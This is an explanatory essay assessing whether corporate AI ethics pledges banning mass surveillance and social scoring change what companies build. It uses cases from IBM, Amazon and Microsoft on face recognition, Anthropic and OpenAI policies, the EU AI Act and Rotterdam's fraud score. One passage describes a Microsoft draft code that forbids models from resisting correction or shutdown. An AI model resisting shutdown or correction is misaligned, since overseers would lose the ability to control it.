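# Do corporate AI ethics pledges with non-negotiable use restrictions change what developers build?

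## What these pledges are and how to tell whether they change anything

Corporate AI ethics pledges are public promises by companies to keep their AI from being used for certain purposes. The most common are mass surveillance, which means monitoring large numbers of people who aren't individually suspected of anything; social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or traits in a way that leaves them worse off in an unrelated setting; and lethal decisions made without a human. Microsoft's statement of AI values dates from 2016, and Google's 2018 principles also named applications it would not pursue.

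A company's AI principles are its public statement of the values and limits that should govern its AI work. A use restriction is a narrower rule that bars anyone from building, selling or using the company's AI for a named purpose. A company makes a pledge when it publicly promises to keep such a rule, and the restriction is non-negotiable if the company says it will not waive it for any client or price.

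A company can keep its pledge without changing what it builds, because it may have promised not to do something it was never going to do. A kept pledge is therefore easy to mistake for one that worked.

### Five places where a company can write the rule

A company can put the same ban in its public principles, in the usage policy that customers accept, in a contract with one client, in a software or model licence, or in the model's trained behaviour. The choice determines whom the rule binds and what anybody can do about a breach.

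A company's public principles bind only the company, and mostly because breaking them would be embarrassing. ConductAtlas' *Six Responsible AI Principles*, a page from a site that tracks company policies, lists Microsoft's principles as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability, and notes that consumers cannot legally enforce them. A manager could cite that list to justify either approving or rejecting a face-matching system for the police.

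Microsoft's usage policy, the *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* (April 2025 version), bars customers from using the company's AI services for social scoring that leads to unfair or harmful treatment, for persistently tracking a person without that person's valid consent, or for face recognition by or for a state or local police department in the United States. A customer who breaks the code may lose access, "at Microsoft's sole discretion". Microsoft can enforce these bans because it runs the service, but the code gives nobody else the power to make it do so. Microsoft can also change the code, and customers must follow the current version.

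Not every entry in that code asks the same of a customer. Microsoft forbids "unlawful tracking, surveillance, stalking, or harassment", which the law forbids already. The clause on police face recognition rules out something that many American police departments may legally buy. Only a rule against something lawful can hold a customer back further than the law does. (The clause on unlawful tracking still has a use: it gives Microsoft grounds to cut a customer off without waiting for a court.)

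A contract covers one client and is negotiable, so it may be stricter or looser than the vendor's general policy. A loose contract may include an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the client use a product for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's own policy forbids it. Restrictions also pass from company to company along a supply chain. For example, Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), a short sheet from a software vendor, consists almost entirely of links to the terms and usage policies of Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business.

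A licence comes with a copy of the software or model, which can then run on machines the developer does not control. The licence's restriction may match a usage policy word for word, but there is no account to suspend. To enforce the restriction, the developer has to find out about the breach and then sue or threaten to sue.

Developers can also train a model to decline certain requests. This safeguard applies at the moment of use, whether or not anyone has read a contract. But the model has little information beyond the request itself. A model asked to tidy a spreadsheet of names, for example, cannot reliably detect that the client will use the list to decide whom to watch.

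On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft rulebook for model behaviour, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, and opened it to six weeks of public comment. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, and any breach of the code counts as a failure, even if the model finishes its task. The code also flatly prohibits help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, violent or sexually explicit content, and offensive cyber operations (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

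Microsoft therefore has two documents with similar names but different purposes. The September draft covers how a model responds to instructions, while the enterprise code covers how clients use the service. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) examines the draft's limits from the point of view of a company that buys AI. The draft applies only to Microsoft's own MAI models, not to other models that Microsoft uses or hosts. It takes priority over the policies of organisations that deploy the models, and those policies take priority over users' preferences. This ranking governs the model's conduct and does not change anyone's duties under law, contracts or service policies.

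The gap appears when a customer runs one of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, where the enterprise code applies but the draft doesn't. An MAI model could also comply with every shutdown order while a client used it for a purpose the enterprise code forbids. The draft can't have had much effect so far, because when Microsoft published it, the company was not yet using it in training and planned a revised version toward the end of 2026 to guide model development from 2027.

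### Statements of ethics with no bans in them

A pledge has to contain a ban before anyone can test whether the ban works. The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026 with backing from some of the largest AI companies, are a useful contrast to pledges that do contain one. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private policy discussions, then ran confidential talks over the autumn and published the result. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people contributed.

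Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the ten headings, including "AI is an essential engine of human progress" and "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". None names a product that a company may not build or a client it may not sell to. The closest is "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". A company selling a targeting system could read that as a ban on autonomous weapons, or as a request that an officer higher in the chain of command take responsibility for what the weapon does.

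The principles are voluntary, and the Ditchley Foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, adds that there is no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. Some participants see this as a merit. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, praising the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values.

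There is still a case for such documents. The detailed text on accountability calls for people to be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. Thesis9 argues that if a company welcomed the principles and then built a system without a way to appeal to a human, campaigners and regulators could more easily show the inconsistency. That seems right for the few passages specific enough to breach. The argument is weaker for the rest, and a company under pressure could always answer that it had never signed anything.

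Publishing principles is by now ordinary behaviour for a large technology company. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that grades big companies on their social effects, compiled a table in September 2024 of companies and the AI principles they cite. These are the counts for the 59 companies that run alphabetically from Acer to Swisscom:

| What the company had | Companies out of 59 |
|---|---|
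| Principles of its own | 55 |
| A committee that oversees ethical AI | 35 |
| A description of how it puts ethical AI into practice | 27 |
| Human rights impact assessments of its AI | 13 |

Including companies later in the alphabet would shift the shares somewhat, but the drop from 55 to 27 is large. Fewer than half of the companies described how they used their principles. Twenty-one of the 59 adopted theirs only in 2023 or 2024, which may explain part of the gap.

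These counts measure disclosure, which only loosely reflects practice. Some companies may apply their principles without writing about it, while others may describe at length practices they don't follow. Every row in the table cites a document, so the table can't show how many companies publish nothing. It also has no column for whether a company rules out any use of its AI, which would be the most useful thing to know here.

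Some companies write bans into their AI policies. *Responsible Use and Development of AI*, the policy of the Indian technology services company Wipro, lists purposes for which staff must not use AI "under any circumstances". The list includes deepfakes that misrepresent real people and automated scoring of individuals by race, religion or other protected characteristics. The policy allows AI in hiring, credit decisions and support for medical decisions, but only with documented sign-off from authorised staff. Despite the list's absolute heading, the policy forbids real-time biometric surveillance only "without explicit legal basis", which roughly means that staff should obey the law. If a statute authorises a client's surveillance, the ban does not apply.

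### Five questions for any case

Suppose a company has put a real ban in a written document that carries some force. The pledge's counterfactual effect is the difference between what the company built with the pledge and what it would have built without it. Nobody can observe what it would have built without the pledge, so the evidence is always indirect. Five questions help to organise that evidence.

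1. Did someone want the barred product, and could the company have supplied it?
2. Did the company refuse the work, withdraw a product or redesign one?
3. Was the pledge the reason, rather than law, cost, weak performance or bad publicity?
4. Did the refusal last?
5. Did another supplier step in?

A ban can change what a company builds only if someone wants to buy the banned product and the company is able to supply it. Tenders, prototypes and rivals' sales can all show demand. But a well-known pledge may deter buyers from asking for such products and engineers from proposing them, so a lack of recorded refusals is equally consistent with a pledge that has no effect and one that works by deterrence. Researchers can partly address this problem by looking at what the company sold before it made the pledge, or at what similar companies without a pledge went on to sell.

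Withdrawals and redesigns leave more public evidence than refusals. When a company withdraws a product or removes a feature, customers notice and outsiders can check. When it turns down a deal in a private meeting, the public hears of it only if someone talks, and the company has an incentive to publicize the refusals that flatter it. The scope of a refusal also matters, because a company may decline one sale but still offer the same system to the next client who describes the purpose more carefully.

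Why a company dropped a product is usually the hardest thing to establish, since companies rarely act for one reason and seldom publish the others. Dropping a profitable product while it was still legal and nobody was protesting is better evidence that the pledge mattered than dropping a weak one the month before a ban took effect. If competitors without a pledge dropped the same product at about the same time, the cause was probably something that affected all of them. Bad publicity is harder to separate from the pledge than other causes are, because critics and staff often cite the pledge when they protest. If a protest succeeded because people could quote the company's own commitments, the pledge was part of the cause.

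How long a refusal must last to count as a real change depends on the product. A one-year pause may cost a company a whole generation of sales if contracts in that market run for ten years, but it costs nothing if the product was still a year from ready. A refusal can also end without an announcement if the company keeps the pledge but interprets it more narrowly.

Displacement occurs when another supplier does the work that one company refused, so a pledge's effect on the buyer is a separate thing to measure from its effect on the developer. If a rival delivers the same system a month later, the pledge has changed what one developer builds but has hardly changed what the buyer gets. If the replacement arrives late, costs more or works badly, the pledge has had some effect on the buyer too.

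An invented company shows how the answers can differ. Pellworth makes software that spots cracked bottles on factory lines. It announces that it will never sell face recognition to the police, at any price. Over the next three years, two police forces ask to buy it, so there is demand. But Pellworth has no face-matching model, no data to train one and no engineer who has built one, so it could not have supplied either force.

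Pellworth turns both police forces down in writing, cites the pledge, and mentions the letters in its annual report. It would have refused without the pledge too, though an outsider who looked only at its conduct would record two principled refusals. The refusal lasts, as expected, because the company loses nothing by maintaining it. Both police forces buy face recognition from another supplier within a few months. An auditor would find no breach, but the pledge has no counterfactual effect, because Pellworth made bottle-inspection software before the pledge and makes the same software now.

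Now suppose Pellworth has a working face matcher, a police force ready to pay for it and no legal barrier to selling it, but shelves the product for good because its staff hold it to the pledge. The police still buy from the other supplier, so the pledge has done little to limit what they can buy, but this time it has changed what Pellworth builds.

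## Bans on mass surveillance

Two companies that promise to stay out of mass surveillance can still disagree about whether to sell the same product to the same police force. Even if they agree on the basic definition, each must still decide whom its ban protects, whether it covers watching one person as well as a crowd, what standard separates acceptable from unacceptable monitoring, and whether it covers data that someone else has already collected.

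### Four choices in the wording

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, answers the question of whom to protect in two different ways. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ordinary customers accept, forbids tracking "a person" without consent, whatever that person's nationality. The company's line with the US military is narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, rejects "mass domestic surveillance" but supports lawful foreign intelligence. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the Department of War is the current name of the US defence department.)

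A ban on "mass" surveillance doesn't cover an operation aimed at one suspect. IBM used the word in 2020, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress about face recognition. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) quotes his opposition to any technology used for "mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms". Anthropic's usage policy also covers monitoring a single person's location, communications or associations, so enforcing it doesn't require deciding how many people count as "mass". But the rule also prohibits ordinary detective work. The policy explicitly forbids monitoring in law enforcement investigations, and its exceptions for surveillance don't mention warrants.

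The standard can be the law, a body of norms or the consent of the people watched. Wipro uses the law, since its ban on real-time biometric surveillance doesn't apply where there is any explicit legal basis. Google's 2018 principles, which the company has since rewritten, relied on internationally accepted norms. In Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*, Peter Asaro, an academic who had organised a letter against Google's military work, objected that the norms on espionage and mass surveillance "are all contested and debated in the international sphere". If governments can't agree on the norms, a product manager can find a plausible reading of them that permits nearly any sale.

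Microsoft and Anthropic mostly use consent to decide which surveillance to prohibit. This test is stricter than it looks in public places, because a camera operator can't get consent from everyone who walks through a railway station.

Some bans also apply only to live monitoring. Wipro's covers real-time surveillance, so it does not cover running the same software on last week's footage. Google's clause covered technologies that "gather or use" information, and "use" would have included data that a client had bought from someone else. The ban in Anthropic's usage policy expressly includes "analysis of previously collected data".

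| Document | Whom it protects | One person or many | Standard | Data already collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 2026 | Anyone | Both | Consent | Covered |
| Anthropic's line with the US military, February 2026 | People in the United States | Many | Democratic values, even where the law allows the practice | Covered, including purchased records |
| Microsoft's enterprise code, April 2025 | Anyone | Both | Consent, and the law for some uses | Not singled out |
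| Wipro's AI policy | Anyone | Both | The law | Outside the ban |
| IBM's letter, 2020 | Anyone | Many | Human rights and IBM's own values | Not mentioned |
| Google's principles, 2018 | Anyone | Both | Accepted international norms | Covered by "use" |

The rule in the first row is the strictest, but it allows exceptions. Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. The broad rule therefore binds a marketing firm more reliably than it binds an intelligence agency, which is far more able to monitor a whole population.

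The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules. The new examples draw partly on surveillance misuse that the company had seen over the previous year, which shows that some customers want what the policy forbids.

### Police, purchased records and foreign intelligence

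Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for other faces. The comparison is called verification if it involves one stored picture, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, and identification if it involves a whole database.

A detective who runs a suspect's photograph against a file of driving licences has one target, but the software compares that photograph with the face of every licence holder. When police connect the same software to street cameras, it checks every passer-by. The street cameras clearly fit the definition of mass surveillance. The licence search fits it if having your picture in the file counts as being monitored, and reasonable people disagree about that.

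A company can avoid arguments over what counts as mass surveillance by naming the specific uses it bans. Anthropic's policy forbids face recognition and predictive policing (using past data to forecast crimes or offenders), among other uses. Quartz describes two bans in the code of conduct for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. One covers any face recognition by or for police departments in the United States. The other covers police anywhere in the world who try to identify people in real time in uncontrolled settings. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* interprets the second ban as a rule about mobile cameras, such as body and dashboard cameras. On that reading, police in France could still match a stored photograph against a file of suspects.

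Bans like these frustrate some buyers. Gizmodo, citing Semafor, reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance. They could still use Claude for other work. In an earlier policy update, Anthropic said it supported appropriate back-office and analytical uses but would continue to restrict tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring.

Purchased data is a harder problem, because nobody has to break a rule to get it. Data brokers buy and resell personal records, including location records from phone apps. A file with no names in it might still show that one phone spends every night at the same house, Tuesday afternoons at a cancer clinic and Fridays at a mosque. Anyone who looks up who lives at the house can then learn that person's name, probable illness and religion without tapping a phone.

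Amodei argues that Anthropic's contracts should bar mass surveillance even where it is legal. Under current law, the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is fairly harmless by itself, but powerful AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for a very large number of people. Amodei concludes that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not kept up with the technology. The argument depends on the change in scale, because an agency that needs a roomful of analysts to study one person can't study everyone, and the law can then allow the purchases without much harm.

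One objection is that Congress knows about the purchases and, despite the bipartisan opposition Amodei mentions, hasn't stopped them. Critics can fairly ask why a supplier should settle a question that elected lawmakers have left open. The best reply is that a supplier who declines a job doesn't change the law, and the agency can still buy the records and look for another vendor. And a ban limited to illegal surveillance would add little to the law.

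Writing a ban on lawful surveillance is difficult. A ban that depends on consent may not cover purchased data, because the broker will say that the phone's owner tapped "agree" when installing a weather app. Anthropic's usage policy also forbids building profiles of people from several sources for sale or disclosure without their consent, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". The policy may therefore allow a profile built for advertising but forbid the same profile built so that police can follow someone, and Anthropic has to learn the purpose to tell them apart. Its guidance on agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) is more concrete. It prohibits compiling profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics and conducting mass surveillance across multiple websites.

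The reach of a ban on mass surveillance depends on whom it protects. An agency that used Claude to sift the phone records of an entire foreign city would be carrying out mass surveillance, but Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance would not cover it. The defence of this gap is that spying on other countries is a normal task of government, and many people who oppose surveillance at home accept it. But the people of that city cannot vote in the country that watches them. The records would also include calls to and from Americans, so a ban limited to domestic surveillance needs a further rule for those calls.

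Some companies also restrict surveillance abroad. Microsoft, for example, cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, over the surveillance of Palestinians.

### IBM drops a product

Face recognition is the best place to look for products that companies gave up, because three large suppliers announced limits within four days in June 2020. IBM went first, on 8 June. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) quotes Krishna's letter: "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". TechRadar reported that IBM later confirmed it would also stop researching and developing the technology.

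IBM had software to sell, and there was demand for it, since police forces were already using Amazon's competing product. IBM withdrew the software for every customer, going further than Amazon or Microsoft did that week.

IBM's reason for the decision is less clear. Krishna appealed to the company's principles of trust and transparency, so IBM at least presented the decision as an application of its pledge. But the letter came two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and during nationwide protests against police violence. Axios also noted evidence that the technology was less accurate for people of colour. Amazon and Microsoft acted in the same week without IBM's principles, which suggests that the protests determined the timing.

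CNBC reported at the time, citing a person familiar with the matter, that face recognition did not bring IBM significant revenue. IBM gave up a real product, but it probably lost little money by doing so.

Whether IBM's withdrawal lasted depends on how one reads "general purpose" in its 2020 letter. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that would match faces for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition and that the system was not for mass surveillance. Both statements can be true, because a system built for one government is not general-purpose, and looking up a suspect in a database is the disputed case described above. But the contract would have surprised anyone who read the letter as a promise to leave the field.

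IBM does not appear to have resumed general sales by late 2026. Its withdrawal of the off-the-shelf product seems lasting, though it left room for custom work.

### Amazon stops selling one feature to one kind of customer

Amazon had more to lose because its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Rekognition, a service that analyses images and video, and law enforcement was willing to buy it. Biometric Update's *FBI trialing Amazon facial biometrics for video processing* describes an FBI pilot that began in early 2018. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, the bureau had collected a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) from phones and surveillance cameras, and agents and analysts had spent three weeks working around the clock to review the footage.

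Civil liberties groups had been trying to end such sales for two years. Crockford, who runs the technology programme at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, recalls that the ACLU and dozens of other groups called on Amazon in May 2018 to stop selling face recognition to government agencies. According to Khalili's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*, Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, defended police use of the technology to employees that year.

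On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year halt on police use of its facial recognition software, saying it hoped to give Congress time to write rules. In May 2021 it extended the halt "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021) but gave no reason.

The original halt is weak evidence for the power of pledges. Amazon had no earlier promise to keep police away from Rekognition, so a pledge can't have caused the decision, and the protests and the long campaign probably did. The extension is better evidence. The protests had faded by then, no federal law required Amazon to continue, and the company could have let the halt expire quietly. (It would have faced criticism, of course. ACLU of Washington quotes a lawyer who argued that the dangers were "identical today".)

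Khalili notes that nobody knew how many police agencies used Rekognition before Amazon's halt, so outsiders can't estimate the lost sales. Amazon kept developing Rekognition and selling it to other customers, so the halt changed only who could use one feature.

Amazon's moratorium was narrower in its binding terms of service than in its announcement. The June 2020 post described a halt to "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* used archived web pages to check the terms. A capture from 24 June doesn't mention the halt, though Amazon may have needed the two weeks after the announcement to draft the terms. Captures from 26 June onward show a halt that covers only face comparison by police in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing persons. Amazon used this narrower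 description in its 2022 statement to shareholders.

In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition, according to a government list of AI projects. The project, called Tyr, would look for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images and videos. Rekognition has separate functions for objects and faces, and customers need separate permission for each, so the FBI could search footage for guns without comparing faces.

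Computer Weekly asked the FBI which functions it could use, and the FBI declined to comment. When asked whether the halt applied to federal agencies at all, Amazon said that it had not relaxed the halt and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation, but it did not answer the question. An outsider therefore can't confirm that Amazon kept its promise, although the episode doesn't prove that Amazon broke it.

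Charles Forrest, a former employee, alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition's biometric services to police in the United Kingdom despite the halt. Amazon denies letting police use the face comparison feature, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

The largest reported use of Rekognition on a population falls outside the halt. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, published in November 2026, summarises a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. According to the investigation, Israel's military uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for a face recognition project. Soldiers had routinely photographed people at checkpoints, including people displaced by airstrikes. The military reportedly used Rekognition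 to look for hostages and suspected terrorists.

If the report is accurate, this is mass surveillance by almost any definition, since most of the people in those photographs can't have been individual suspects. But Amazon's halt covers only police use in criminal investigations, so it doesn't apply to an army. An AWS spokesperson told The Guardian that the company has no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. It is therefore also unclear how Amazon would detect violations of the halt, although in the 2022 shareholder statement it promised to suspend any Rekognition customer it found breaking the terms.

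As of 2026, the halt has lasted six years, although Amazon first announced it for only one. It covers one feature and one type of customer, and Amazon's public position leaves room for use by federal agencies and foreign armies.

### Microsoft refuses sales it was not making

Microsoft's refusals began before the 2020 protests. Reuters reported in 2019 that the company had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Microsoft president Brad Smith said the software, trained mostly on pictures of white men, would lead officers to stop too many innocent women and minorities. Microsoft had a working product and a willing buyer, so this refusal passes the test that the invented bottle-inspection company failed. But Smith objected on grounds of both human rights and accuracy, and a more accurate product would have removed the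 second objection. The public also knows about the refusal because Smith chose to talk about it.

On 11 June 2020, the day after Amazon's announcement, Smith promised that Microsoft would not sell face recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights". He said the company was not selling it to them at the time, so the promise cost Microsoft only sales it might have made to them later.

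The ACLU doubted that Microsoft wanted to keep facial recognition from police for long. Fortune (2020) quotes ACLU lawyer Matt Cagle, who called on Microsoft to stop promoting state laws that would "legitimize and expand the police use of facial recognition". On this view, Microsoft was refusing to sell to police while lobbying for the conditions under which it could start. Microsoft could answer that it had openly said it wanted regulation. Its pledge is consistent with both accounts, since it ends when Congress passes a suitable law.

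Two years later, Microsoft restricted access to its face recognition tools. From 21 June 2022, new customers had to apply to use them, and existing customers had one year to get approval for their particular uses. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) lists the restricted features, which included verifying a face, identifying one from a group and recognising celebrities. This is stronger evidence of a changed product than the 2020 promise, because customers now had to justify uses that had previously been open to them. Microsoft presented the change as an application of its own responsible AI standard, and no national law required it.

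In May 2024 Microsoft extended the police ban to a newer line of products by adding it to the code of conduct for the Azure OpenAI Service. The first version left out the words "for facial recognition purposes", so it appeared to bar US police from the whole service. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* reports that Microsoft called this an accident and restored the missing words. A department could still use the service to summarise reports, which is probably worth more to Microsoft than face matching because the service mainly sells language models.

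The ban on police face recognition remains in the April 2025 version of the enterprise code, and the condition Smith set in 2020 still appears to be unmet. In September 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). The bill would let agencies use such systems only with explicit authorisation from Congress (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). Microsoft's refusal continues for as long as there is no national law, so its length reflects Congress's inaction as much as the company's position.

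## Bans on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring by companies and public bodies since 2 February 2025, so a company that promises European customers not to build such systems is mostly promising to obey the law. Microsoft's promise to keep face recognition from US police, by contrast, lasts until Congress passes a law.

### The three conditions in EU law

Article 5 of the Act lists practices that nobody may sell or use in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* split the ban on social scoring into three conditions. A system breaks the ban only if it meets all of them:

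1. A company or public body puts the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, from their social behaviour or from known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
3. The score leads to worse treatment, and that treatment either happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

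Nearly any software that rates people over time will meet the condition about evaluation. Personal characteristics include income, address, health and type of car, and a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Most disputes will therefore be about how people are treated. An extra fraud inspection counts as worse treatment even if it does the person no measurable harm. The ban can apply even if the AI system doesn't make the decision alone, provided its score plays a large enough part, and even if one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. So a supplier can't escape the ban just by leaving the final decision to its client's staff.

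One of the Commission's examples is a town that rates its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those who score badly. Behaviour that lowers a score includes returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day and not volunteering enough.

A Commission official told reporters that the guidelines are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. A court could therefore interpret the bans differently. The online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover for every practice on the list.

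The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the social scoring ban, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives 2 December as the date these bans take effect.

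A delay in the same package matters more for scoring. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit and insurance as "high-risk", which means they are legal but come with duties such as risk management and human oversight. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the duties for these systems have moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, a scoring product that falls just outside the ban has few obligations under the Act, although data protection law still applies to it.

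### What companies promise instead

Microsoft's enterprise code is fairly close to the EU rule because it bars social scoring that leads to unfair or harmful treatment. Other companies' bans cover different practices.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "high-stakes automated decisions" among three uses the company rules out, and gives "social credit" as an example. This restriction depends on whether a person or software makes the decision, while the EU ban depends on what data is used and how people are treated as a result. Suppose software rates people by their shopping and friendships, and an official reads each score before refusing someone a housing grant. OpenAI could say that a human made the decision, but the system would probably breach the EU ban. Software that rejects a loan application by itself because the applicant's income is too low makes a high-stakes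 automated decision, but it isn't social scoring.

The contract clause that puts OpenAI's line into effect is narrower. It covers "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities", meaning law, regulation or department policy. If none of these requires a human to approve a particular decision, the clause doesn't stop the department from automating it. (OpenAI also runs its own safety filters on the service, so the clause isn't its only safeguard.)

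Wipro bars automated scoring based on race, religion and other protected characteristics, however mild the consequences, so in that respect its rule is stricter than the EU ban. But the rule would not cover the town that punishes late library books, because the town could compute its score without any protected characteristic. Wipro tells its developers to follow the AI Act for systems that reach Europe, so they would have to follow the EU ban there. Wipro's outright ban would not stop a city elsewhere from ordering the same system.

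### Five products that resemble social scoring

Credit scores, tenant checks, insurance prices, workplace ratings and welfare-fraud scores all rate people and can leave them worse off. If AI produces the rating from a record built up over time, whether the product is legal depends only on the condition about treatment.

| Product | What usually keeps it outside the ban | What could bring it inside |
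|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Financial records inform a financial decision | Personal characteristics unrelated to repayment |
| Tenant screening | Rent and debt records inform a letting decision | Social media activity or other data with no bearing on the tenancy |
| Insurance pricing | Driving records lead to a proportionate rise in a motor premium | Bank spending records that set the price of life insurance |
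| Workplace ratings | Records of someone's work inform decisions about that work | Private behaviour that lowers a work rating |
| Welfare-fraud scores | Relevant, lawfully collected benefit records guide checks | A spouse's nationality, or behaviour on social platforms |

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a German credit score was profiling, and the Commission thinks such a score may also count as an evaluation under the ban. Ordinary credit scoring remains legal because a history of missed payments has an obvious connection to a loan. EU consumer credit law also specifies which data lenders may use and forbids them to take information from social networks.

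The guidelines don't discuss tenant screening, so its row in the table is based on an analogy with housing loans. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) includes complaints from consultation respondents that the Act's high-risk list, the tier below the ban, doesn't clearly cover tenant screening either. A landlord's software could therefore fall outside both the ban and the high-risk duties.

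The Commission accepts motor insurers' use of in-car devices that report speeding, provided the premium rises in proportion to the risk. It also accepts specific evaluations of employees. Passengers' star ratings of drivers are even less likely to fall under the ban, because adding up human opinions may not involve AI. That changes if a platform combines the stars with other data and has an AI system rate the drivers.

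Welfare-fraud scoring is the hardest of the five to classify as banned or allowed. The Commission accepts that agencies have a legitimate reason to check claims and allows them to estimate fraud risk from relevant data. But several of its examples of banned scoring are also fraud models. Two vendors could sell products with the same name and purpose, and one could be breaking the law because its product uses a few extra columns of data.

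### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

Rotterdam used such a model from 2017 to 2021 and reportedly first developed it with the consultancy Accenture. Every year, the city fed the model hundreds of details about each welfare recipient, from address to mental health history to hobbies, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The model gave each person a fraud risk score. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which carries the reporters' story, says there were roughly 30,000 recipients and that officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate.

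Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, rebuilt the system and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender when they tested it. *Rotterdam Risk Score* adds that language skill, one of the traits behind the difference in scores, can be a proxy for ethnicity. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told the reporters that the system amounted to "random guessing" (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

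Rotterdam's machine-learning system predates the ban but is a good test of it. The system evaluated people using personal characteristics in records updated every year. People with the highest scores faced investigation, which counts as unfavourable treatment under the guidelines even if the investigator finds nothing. Having officials choose the cases doesn't exempt the system if the score weighed heavily in their choice, and picking people from the top of a ranked list suggests that it did.

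The remaining question is whether the data came from an unrelated setting. The city would probably fail if it argued that all the data came from welfare, even though a welfare office might well learn about someone's hobbies and mental health while helping that person look for work. The Commission asks whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the score, and hobbies have very little to do with fraud. An address is easier to defend, since a benefit can depend on where someone lives and with whom. Even if a court accepted the data, the city would have to justify investigating people because of a score that was biased and close to random.

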